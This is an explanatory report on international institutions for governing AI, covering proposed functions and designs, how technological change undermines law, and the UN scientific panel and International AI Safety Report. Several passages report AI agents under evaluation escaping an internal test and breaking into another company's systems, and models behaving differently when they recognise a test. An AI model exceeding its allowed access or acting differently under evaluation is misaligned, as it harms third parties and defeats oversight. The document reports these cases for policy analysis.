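# International institutions for governing AI: their functions, their designs and how they cope with technological change

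## What international institutions for AI would do

An international institution is a standing arrangement among states. Some, like the World Health Organization, have a founding treaty, a staff and a budget. Others are little more than regular meetings, like those of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies that has no charter. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed dozens of institutions of both kinds for artificial intelligence (AI), and a few exist as of December 2026. The proposals include panels of scientists who would report to governments, bodies that would write safety standards or inspect data centers, and a shared laboratory modeled on CERN, the European particle-physics center.

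### Terms

A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that formally accept it. Soft law means principles, codes and declarations that states agree on without being legally bound by them. One example is the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. States can often agree on soft law when treaty talks stall, and it sometimes changes what they do even though it is not binding.

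An intergovernmental organization is a body that states set up together, normally by treaty, with its own organs and staff. In a recent example, twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, but the choice of label makes no difference in international law.

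A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing. Compute is the computing work, or the chips that do it, used to train or run AI. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. People who design institutions are interested in compute because large training runs need many chips, and outsiders can find and count chips more easily than they can judge how dangerous a model is.

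### Why some AI problems cross borders

Someone in one country can use a model from a second country to attack a hospital in a third. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats such harm as an externality, meaning that it falls on people who had no part in causing it. Its examples include newly invented toxic chemicals, malware that keeps changing its own code, and accidents with systems that people rely on for high-stakes work. If the paper is right, strict national rules may not protect even the country that adopts them, because its people remain exposed to what developers elsewhere release.

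In 2023 this was mostly a forecast. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that such a local failure could spread across national boundaries. That is still a prediction, though the breach had already crossed from one company to another. Figures on how often computer attacks cross borders give weaker support. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites a count by the EU's cybersecurity agency of 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024, of which 322 (about 3 percent) affected several member states. The count includes incidents that did not involve AI. The case for international action rests more on how bad a cross-border incident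 could be than on how common such incidents are.

Competition makes national rules harder to adopt. A government that imposes costly safety duties may fear that developers under laxer governments will pull ahead, and if every government reasons this way, all of them end up with weaker rules than they wanted. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give this regulatory race to the bottom as a reason for common rules, and add that the companies involved can operate in many jurisdictions at once. Two steps in 2026 are consistent with this worry, though governments also have other reasons to delay or soften rules. The EU postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, and a US executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Tanner,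 Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report both steps, and also that the EU warned against a race to the bottom in a statement at a UN meeting that July.

Where countries do regulate, their rules may not fit together. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a discussion among policy specialists, who found that national requirements differ in terminology, definitions and scope. Some of them argued that reconciling these differences is hardest for small organizations and public agencies. Ho and colleagues add that developers may keep their products out of countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable. Common rules have a drawback too, since the standard that every government can accept may be the weakest one proposed.

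The remaining problem is access, which for many governments is the main one. The United States holds roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China holds 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for all other countries. Buying access to foreign models closes only part of the gap. Ho and colleagues point out that a model may work badly in local languages or cost too much, and that people may lack the internet service or training to use it. In the UN's consultation before its July meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Existing institutions also differ in how much they prioritize access. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen AI agreements and bodies from 0 to 2 on how strongly they emphasize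 closing the divide. Of the eight Western-led ones, six scored 0 and none scored 2. The scores are based on the researchers' reading of official texts, so they measure stated priorities rather than spending.

### Eight functions and four institutions

The names of proposed AI institutions are a poor guide to what they would do. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), describes two separate plans for an "International AI Organization". One would be a forum for discussion and standard-setting that works through soft law. The other would certify whole countries, and its members would put up trade barriers against those that fail. It is easier to begin with functions, the jobs that somebody would have to do whatever the institution is called. Ho and colleagues list eight, in two groups.

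Research, development and diffusion:

- Conduct or support AI safety research: study the dangerous capabilities and failures of AI systems, and work out how to train and deploy systems more safely.
- Build consensus on opportunities and risks: give governments a shared account of what AI can do and how they might limit its dangers.
- Develop frontier AI: build cutting-edge systems.
- Distribute and enable access to AI: supply such systems to people who lack them, along with the education, infrastructure and business support that make them useful.

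Rule-making and enforcement:

- Set safety norms and standards: write guidelines for how companies develop and deploy AI and how governments regulate it.
- Support implementation: help countries put those standards into practice.
- Monitor compliance: carry out audits and evaluations, and issue certificates or licenses.
- Control inputs: manage or track the models, compute and data that go into potentially dangerous systems.

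Ho and colleagues match different functions to different problems. For incompatible regulation, they consider only standards and help with implementation useful. For unequal access, they recommend a shared account of AI's opportunities and some means of distribution, perhaps with joint development as well. For rivalry between states, they suggest monitoring and control of inputs. Almost all the functions could help prevent accidents and misuse, but only consensus, standards and implementation get a "yes". The other five, including safety research, get a "maybe". They are unsure whether an international effort would make that research faster or extend its reach.

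They then group the functions into four model institutions, each with precedents. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does by assessing climate research for governments. One IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce in 2023. Governments can more easily politicize a panel that has no settled science behind it.

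An Advanced AI Governance Organization would handle the rule-making functions. It would set standards, help countries meet them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which checks how countries oversee aviation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. Standard-setting is slow compared with the pace of AI development, and states would need a reason to join. Because billions of people already use AI, someone would also have to decide which systems are dangerous enough to fall under the rules.

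The Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI systems and spread access to them, much as Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines in low-income countries. It could also encourage states to accept safety rules by giving access only to those that do. But the risk of misuse would grow as its systems became more capable and more widely available.

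The last of the four, an AI Safety Project, would bring together researchers, engineers and compute to work on safety, modeled on CERN or the fusion-energy project ITER. It would need access to models that companies guard as their most valuable property, and it might draw safety researchers away from the labs building frontier models.

These are idealized types. Ho and colleagues say that a Commission and a Safety Project would be easy to combine, and they do not claim that their grouping is the best one.

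### Seven models

Maas and Villalobos collected 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models, based on the kind of older body each proposal resembles.

| Model | Work | Older bodies it imitates | Nearest institution in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establish the facts, without prescribing policy | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
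| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Bring states to agree on a response, often through soft law | Climate treaty conferences, OECD, G7, G20 | No separate institution; the Governance Organization sets norms |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules, help states apply them, certify industries or countries | ICAO, International Maritime Organization, World Trade Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
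| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Stop dangerous production or spread through bans, licenses, inspection and export controls | IAEA, Nuclear Suppliers Group | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Stabilization and emergency response | Reduce systemic weaknesses, give warning, coordinate the response | Financial Stability Board, UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction | None |
| International joint research | Pool money and talent for a common scientific goal | CERN, ITER, International Space Station | AI Safety Project; in part the Frontier AI Collaborative |
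| Distribution of benefits and access | Supply a technology to those without it, sometimes on conditions | Gavi, Global Fund, IAEA nuclear fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The clearest difference is that the eight functions do not include emergency response. Maas and Villalobos also found few proposals for it, but a great many for some sort of "IAEA for AI".

Maas and Villalobos also separate agreement about facts from agreement about what to do. Ho and colleagues have a single consensus function, which covers both risks and "possible strategies" for reducing them, and they give it to scientists. The distinction matters because governments can accept the same evidence and still want opposite policies. Coordination and enforcement are also separate functions. A body that helps willing regulators write similar rules needs expertise and good relations with them, while one that catches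 rule-breakers needs powers of inspection. States will accept the first kind of body long before the second. Ho and colleagues give both jobs to a single organization, so Maas and Villalobos had to list it under two of their models.

The longer list puts all joint research in one category, which includes projects that would only study safety, projects that would build AI for public benefit, and even plans for a single international facility with a monopoly on advanced development. Ho and colleagues treat safety research and frontier development as separate functions, which helps when judging whether a joint laboratory would reduce a danger or add to it.

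### Five routes

None of these functions necessarily requires a new organization. Maas and Villalobos distinguish five routes to governing AI across borders, and only two involve founding an organization.

A country's domestic rules can also affect AI in other countries. Export controls on AI chips directly limit other countries' access to them. Other rules spread through the market, because companies that must meet EU rules to sell in Europe often find it simplest to follow them everywhere, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect. Governments can influence other countries this way without negotiating, but the option is open mainly to those that have a large market or control something scarce.

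States can also apply existing international law to AI. Much of that law, including human rights law and the laws of war, is general enough for lawyers to argue that it already covers AI. Tallberg and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which states could bring under the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians without amending any treaty. Where interpretation is not enough, states can adapt the treaties and bodies they have. A 2015 amendment added provisions on automated vehicles to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and one proposal would give the G20 a coordinating committee for AI.

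Most entries in the table above are modelled on past institutions. Proposals for new kinds of institution are rarer. One is "regulatory markets", in which governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them.

Maas and Villalobos concentrate on creating new institutions modeled on existing ones, since a new body might suit a technology as novel as advanced AI better than an old one. They do not claim this would be easy. States have lately preferred to extend existing norms and bodies, and the United States has moved from treaties toward nonbinding agreements. Three years later, the record is mixed. The World AI Cooperation Organization came out of a treaty signing, but the UN General Assembly created its scientific panel by resolution, which no country has to ratify.

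### From the 2023 lists to 2026

Later writers still use the vocabulary of both papers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the four institutions of Ho and colleagues, and *Global Governance of AI*, an online map from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, draws its categories partly from Maas and Villalobos. But the two papers' descriptions of existing efforts are out of date. In 2023 Ho and colleagues could name existing efforts for only three of the eight functions: early consensus-building at the OECD and elsewhere, technical standards from two international standards bodies, and export controls on chips by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

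Since then a regime complex has developed, which is a set of overlapping institutions with none ranked above the others. The UN panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), and all 193 UN member states met in Geneva days later to discuss AI governance. Progress on checking compliance has been slower. In September 2026 leaders of more than 30 countries proposed exploring a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

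As of December 2026, international bodies assess the science of AI, host political talks, write technical standards, help countries apply ethical guidelines and build capacity, and do some joint safety testing. National export controls are the main way of controlling AI inputs. No international body verifies limits on AI development, builds frontier models for its members or coordinates the response to an AI emergency.

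## How technological change undermines rules and institutions

Governments that set up institutions for AI have to choose when to do it. Discussions of this choice usually start with the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, regulators can steer it easily, but they do not know what its effects will be. Once the effects are plain, companies have invested in the technology and people depend on it, so it is expensive to change. Governments have acted too early in some cases and too late in others. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2001 moratorium, after which the United States fell behind in stem-cell research, and the two decades in which governments did little about social media.

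International lawyers have sometimes tried to regulate technologies much too early. Liu, Maas and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, list a 1960s proposal for a "Center of the Earth Treaty", efforts in the 1970s to regulate weather control, and the deep-sea mining provisions of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. All of these were based on mistaken expectations of what the technology could do. Early bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers turned out better, probably because those weapons were close to use and their harm was easy to describe. Neither is usually true of a general-purpose technology like AI. Liu and colleagues add that a treaty written around a fixed list of expected dangers can leave lawyers less able to deal with unexpected ones.

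*Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* uses the term "pacing problem" for innovation that outstrips regulators' capacity. The EU ran into this problem with its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and legislators then hurried to add rules for generative AI.

Writing rules faster would only partly help, because a technology can disrupt the law long after its invention. Liu and colleagues distinguish three obstacles to a new use: nobody has invented the means, nobody has noticed the possibility, or nobody has acted on it. These obstacles can disappear at different times. In 2019, for example, two American writers proposed linking AI to US nuclear forces so that the country could respond to a very fast attack. If a government did this, it would create new legal problems without any new invention. An institution that watches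 only for new models would miss such changes.

### Rules for the technology or for its effects

Maas (2025), in *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, argues that many approaches to governing AI will prove too static. The book offers a framework for following change in AI's uses, in international law and in relations among institutions. It starts by dividing AI into four layers, which Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, summarizes. Facial recognition illustrates them:

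- **Techniques** are the algorithms and methods, such as training a neural network on photographs.
- **Capabilities** are the functions that techniques make possible, such as matching a face to a name.
- **Applications** put a capability to work in a particular field, such as policing.
- **Sociotechnical impacts** are the resulting changes in behavior, social relations and power. People might stay away from a protest because cameras could identify them.

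Rules aimed at the upper layers of this list go out of date easily. In 2019 Virginia banned nonconsensual deepfake pornography, and California and China soon passed their own deepfake bans. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, Liu and colleagues objected that ordinary editing could also produce convincing fakes. They had good reason to worry that propagandists might find machine-written text more useful than video.

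Maas would have regulators begin with the change in what people and organizations can do, and then ask what kind of problem it creates. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) introduced six kinds, which Maas calls "problem logics", and the book keeps them:

- Ethical challenges, such as an algorithm that discriminates against some applicants.
- Security threats, such as criminals using AI to break into computers.
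- Physical safety risks, such as a self-driving car that crashes.
- Structural changes, in which AI alters everyone's incentives. Faster weapons may push rival states to automate their own decisions, even if nobody misuses anything.
- Common benefits, where the danger is that useful systems never reach the people who need them.
- Governance disruption, where AI changes the law or the institutions that make and enforce it.

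The same system can raise several of these problems, and each may call for a different institution.

For advanced AI, however, Chesterman reports that Maas prefers to focus on capabilities rather than the last layer. Bans on techniques are a poor fit because the same technique can have both harmless and harmful uses. Bans on particular harms have worked better in the past, but negotiators must first agree on how to define the harm. One proposed ban, on using AI in nuclear command, has gained some support.

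### How AI changes the law

The framework's account of governance disruption grew out of *International Law Does Not Compute* (Maas, 2019), which described three possible effects of AI on international law: development, displacement and destruction. A single technology can have all three effects. In an example from Liu and colleagues, drones require new rules on no-fly zones, let police replace some older methods of surveillance, and help gangs smuggle drugs past existing controls.

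Development means amending the law while keeping its aims. Liu and colleagues give four reasons why lawyers might need to do this. A new activity may have no rule, it may be unclear which rule applies, an old rule may cover too much or too little, or an old rule may have become obsolete. In international shipping, for example, maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, so states have to amend it before crewless ships can operate under the same rules as other ships. Making these changes is tedious but does not threaten the purpose of maritime law.

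Displacement means that AI takes over legal work or makes it unnecessary. Maas (2021), in *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*, considers three forms: automated rule-making and arbitration, automated monitoring and enforcement, and systems that control behavior directly in place of law. The second form could plausibly be used in arms control, where a treaty body could have AI search satellite images for undeclared missile sites, which human analysts would otherwise do. A state might then plant false data to fool the system. Maas, in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, would therefore automate only the parts of international law that are uncontested or where the system is hard to deceive. In 2019 Maas already thought a broad shift to automated international law was unlikely.

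Destruction is the erosion of a legal regime, and Maas gives the example of cyberweapons. Unlike missiles, which inspectors can count, cyberweapons are code with no clear physical signature, so states struggle to define what they would be limiting. Politics can also block adaptation. A UN group of government experts has met every year since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons but has made little progress, partly because its members disagree about definitions. Chesterman observes that the states most able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even nonbinding commitments.

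These examples show states failing to agree on new rules, not AI bringing down a working regime, so there is less evidence for destruction than for development. Maas's 2019 forecast was nonetheless pessimistic. Lawyers could in principle patch many of the gaps, but Maas expected this to be difficult, and expected the military advantages of AI to give powerful states less reason to obey existing rules.

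### Power and skills

That forecast is about power, but critics find too little about it in the later book. Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of "we" in it and asks who is supposed to act. A few companies control most of the computing power, cloud services and model development that a regulator would need to reach. According to Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford's AI Index for 2022. States are cautious about binding these firms. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

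Rayón-Viña similarly complains that Maas says little about why those who profit from secrecy or speed would accept restraints. Her other criticism is that many administrations lack the specialists to use the framework, which requires officials to work out which kind of problem they face and coordinate across many sectors. Maas expects networks of recognized experts to help, but does not explain in detail who would pay for or oversee them. An international institution could do some of this analysis for smaller governments, though they would then depend on its judgment.

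In response to doubts about international cooperation, Maas argues that the political conditions for governing a technology have often changed suddenly and can do so again. Chesterman partly agrees, since the IAEA was created after Hiroshima and the UN after a world war. But a government that waits for a crisis acts late, when, according to Collingridge's dilemma, a technology is more expensive to control.

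### Design assumptions that no longer hold

Open-weight models weaken the assumption, common in proposals for AI institutions, that governments can control a dangerous capability through the few companies that have it. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run or modify the models, and nobody can recall the copies. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading closed ones. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, less than two weeks after launching it. Rules that bind only the leading companies may therefore delay the spread of a capability by only months. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted US controls on exporting model weights, but they covered only certain closed models, and the next administration declined to enforce them.

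Compute thresholds depend on the idea that training largely determines what a model can do. Developers and users can now get much better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, make many attempts or work as a team of copies. The compute this takes does not count toward the training total, so a model under the threshold may do work that regulators expected only from models above it. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, argues that a rapid shift toward compute at run time would derail governance by training thresholds and make open weights less important, because people without many chips could not get the best performance from them. Tests before release may also underestimate a model, because a user can later spend more on running it than the testers did. Improvements in chips make thresholds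 outdated too. The United States raised its definition of a supercomputer more than 400-fold between 1991 and 2001.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it harder to assign responsibility. Law generally assigns duties to people, companies and states, and enforcement usually begins by finding out which of them acted and where. An agent can take thousands of steps on computers in several countries without a person choosing each one. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, argues that such systems change the conditions under which anyone can attribute responsibility. Chesterman proposes, as a minimum, that every AI system's actions should be traceable to a person, company or state. Investigators could trace the agents in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face to OpenAI, but they might find it harder to trace agents that run on an anonymous user's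 copy of an open-weight model.

The breach also matters for regulating models that companies keep for internal use. Product regulation usually starts when a company offers something to the public, and the US early-access scheme also depends on release. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that the agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation, so they could harm another company without any customer using them. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to release future ones at all. An institution that waits for a release would never examine a model that stays inside the company. To cover such models, its rules would have to apply during development, when outsiders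 know least about them.

Faster research can also make review schedules too slow. A body that reviews its rules every few years relies on research moving at roughly the speed of human teams. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer's daily code output in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. More code does not mean proportionally more progress, and the share of research that AI directs is a better measure. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. If that share keeps rising, several generations of models could be released and replaced between two reviews.

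### How quickly the effects arrive

Society may not change as fast as AI research does. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has advanced rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. This result is compatible with Anthropic's figures, which describe work under human supervision.

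If Kapoor and colleagues are right, governments have more time than the pace of model releases suggests, at least where hospitals, courts or other organizations must first adopt a system. Governments could manage AI there largely through rules on adoption, and an institution would need to track how those organizations use AI as well as what the newest model can do. Institutions cause some of the delays themselves, so they would also need to consider which ones to shorten. Kapoor and colleagues ask, for example, whether regulators could shorten clinical trials and make drug testing more efficient. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they also want societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risks.

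Their argument is weaker for harms that do not depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without the company first changing how it worked. Torreggiani and colleagues also warn that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. This could be true even if adoption is slow, as long as control develops even more slowly. This suggests that an international institution should have different timetables for different dangers. Negotiators could take a few years over standards for medical AI, but a warning about agents breaking into computer systems would have to reach other governments within hours.

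## Assessing the science for governments

Before governments can set timetables for different AI dangers, they need some shared view of which dangers are serious. One way to get it is a scientific assessment, in which experts read the existing research and report which conclusions it supports, how sure they are and where researchers disagree. The experts normally don't run experiments, and they leave policy choices to governments.

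### The climate and ozone panels

The IPCC, which two UN agencies founded in 1988, has an elaborate procedure for writing its reports. Its member governments, now 195, first set the mandate for each report by agreeing on an outline. Governments and observer organizations then nominate scientists, and elected officers of the IPCC choose the authors. The authors review published research and grade their conclusions in fixed terms, so that "likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66 percent. Other scientists comment on the first draft, and both scientists and governments comment on the second. For the 2021 volume on the physics of climate, the authors had to deal with about 78,000 comments.

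In the last step, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on every sentence, while authors in the room make sure the wording still matches the chapters. Delegates do not edit the chapters. Governments find it harder to dismiss a summary they have approved, but the process is slow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts a full cycle at six to seven years and adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized.

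Governments' approval of a report does not guarantee that negotiators will use it. In October 2018 governments approved an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, which they had asked for. Two months later Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait stopped a climate conference from formally welcoming it.

Science informs decisions more directly under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its member states must review their controls at least every four years, and expert panels report to them before each review. One panel assesses the ozone layer, and another assesses how its loss affects health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel works out whether industry can replace a chemical, and at what cost. Governments decide on the controls after reading these reports, which they do not approve line by line. They can tighten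 limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without ratifying anything new.

The technology panel also answers much narrower questions. Richer countries agreed to stop using methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, by 2005, but a country could apply for an exemption if its farmers had no workable alternative. A committee of the panel checked each application and recommended a tonnage, and the member states decided. The panel can give such specific advice because the treaty lists chemicals and sets a limit for each. AI has no equivalent yet, so an AI panel can describe a problem that no institution has to make a decision about.

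### The UN scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, a resolution of 26 August 2025. Its forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesize existing research in an annual report, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They can also publish thematic briefs when they think it necessary. Their mandate excludes military AI.

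More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The UN Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, following the rules in the resolution. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, no more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve.

The General Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member's alleged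 links to state institutions. Britain voted in favor but urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

The panel first met on 3 March 2026. It elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online before releasing a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments met for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

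In that report the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concludes that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. According to one study, the length of software tasks that agents could complete was doubling every four to seven months. The panel expected agents "soon" to handle work that takes programmers days or weeks, and by December they often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

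Safety tests are less reliable. A model may have memorized the answers during training, or recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. The panel also found that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share.

The report also covers who builds AI and who benefits. In 2025 private companies produced 91 percent of notable models. US institutions produced 59 models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Developers give little attention to most of the world's 7,000 languages, which can be dangerous. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease. The screening prevented blindness because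 a care network already existed to treat the patients it identified.

The panel acknowledges that it could not settle some questions. Among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15 percent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. The members could not say whether productivity gains on single tasks will produce gains across an economy, or how much AI raises the risk of an intentionally created pandemic. They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument but found little evidence on whether these instruments work. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

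The UN Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September, about two months after the breach, as an "advance unedited version". The panel concluded that the breach had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

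The panel plans further briefs on subjects including child safety, the environment and whether governance instruments work. Its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue. The Dialogue is set for 3–4 May 2027 in New York, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

### The International AI Safety Report

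The International AI Safety Report is older and narrower than the UN panel. It covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, and leaves out most of what the panel covers on jobs, languages and development. Governments asked for the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it and, according to the UK government (2025), agreed to provide the secretariat until the report has a permanent international home.

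The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. The latest appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The nominees give only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content, so governments cannot veto any of it.

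Within months of the first edition, its leaders decided that a yearly cycle was too slow. "The field is advancing far too fast for a single annual report," Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They therefore decided to publish shorter updates between editions. The International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025), published on 15 October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. Its *Second Key Update* (2025), published in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Counting the edition that followed in February, governments received three assessments in less than four months.

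Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The panel cites the Safety Report for one of its main conclusions, an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, and on companies' control over safety testing. A government should therefore be careful about treating agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

### How the four compare

| | Speed | Independence | Government control | Access to company data |
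|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Six to seven years per cycle | Scientists write the chapters; governments nominate many of them | Governments agree on the outline and approve the summary line by line | Seldom essential, since most of the evidence is public |
| Montreal Protocol panels | Full assessments every four years; technology reports every year | Experts write the reports, some of them from industry | Governments set the questions and decide on controls, but do not approve the text | Industry experts take part; governments must report production and trade |
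| UN scientific panel | Yearly, with briefs in between | Members serve in a personal capacity; the UN does not approve findings | The General Assembly sets the mandate and appoints members | No power to demand it |
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly, with updates after a few months | Writers have full discretion | Governments nominate advisers, who give technical feedback | No power to demand it |

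The two AI bodies are faster partly because governments do not approve their text, which also gives governments less of a stake in the result. The faster pace leaves outside scientists less time to find mistakes. The ozone panels have better access to company data than either AI body, because their member states must report how much of each controlled chemical they produce, import and export. AI developers can largely choose what to publish.

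### Unsettled science

Critics questioned the idea of an "IPCC for AI" before either AI body existed. One objection in the LawAI review is that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, while researchers still disagree about some of AI's risks. Without decisive evidence, a panel might start disputes among scientists instead of settling them.

The older cases suggest that governments can act with less scientific certainty than this objection assumes they need. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC expected unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect to take at least another decade, but governments signed the UN climate convention two years later. They also signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. In both cases, though, researchers already understood much of the underlying physics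 or chemistry, and no comparable theory predicts what the next AI model will be able to do.

The UN panel has shown that 40 experts from very different countries can agree on a text in about three months. The panel is most confident about things that people can count, such as test scores and where models come from. It is much less certain about the claims that would justify the most expensive policies, including claims about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Governments can use the report to decide what to monitor and which research to fund, but it is less useful for deciding how strict a limit on AI development should be.

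Another objection in the LawAI review is that researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data they need, and this objection has held up better. Climate scientists around the world can check the same temperature records, but much of the evidence about a frontier model belongs to the company that built it, and the UN panel is only allowed to synthesize existing research. More time will not solve this problem, because governments would have to require disclosure or companies would have to give independent evaluators deeper access.

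### Political influence

A US government representative warned that authoritarian regimes might influence international bodies on AI and complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, the Inquirer reported. The preliminary report gives little support to the fear that any one government controls the panel. Two Americans and two Chinese scientists are among the members, and the report's findings on concentration, which no government could delete, are awkward for both countries.

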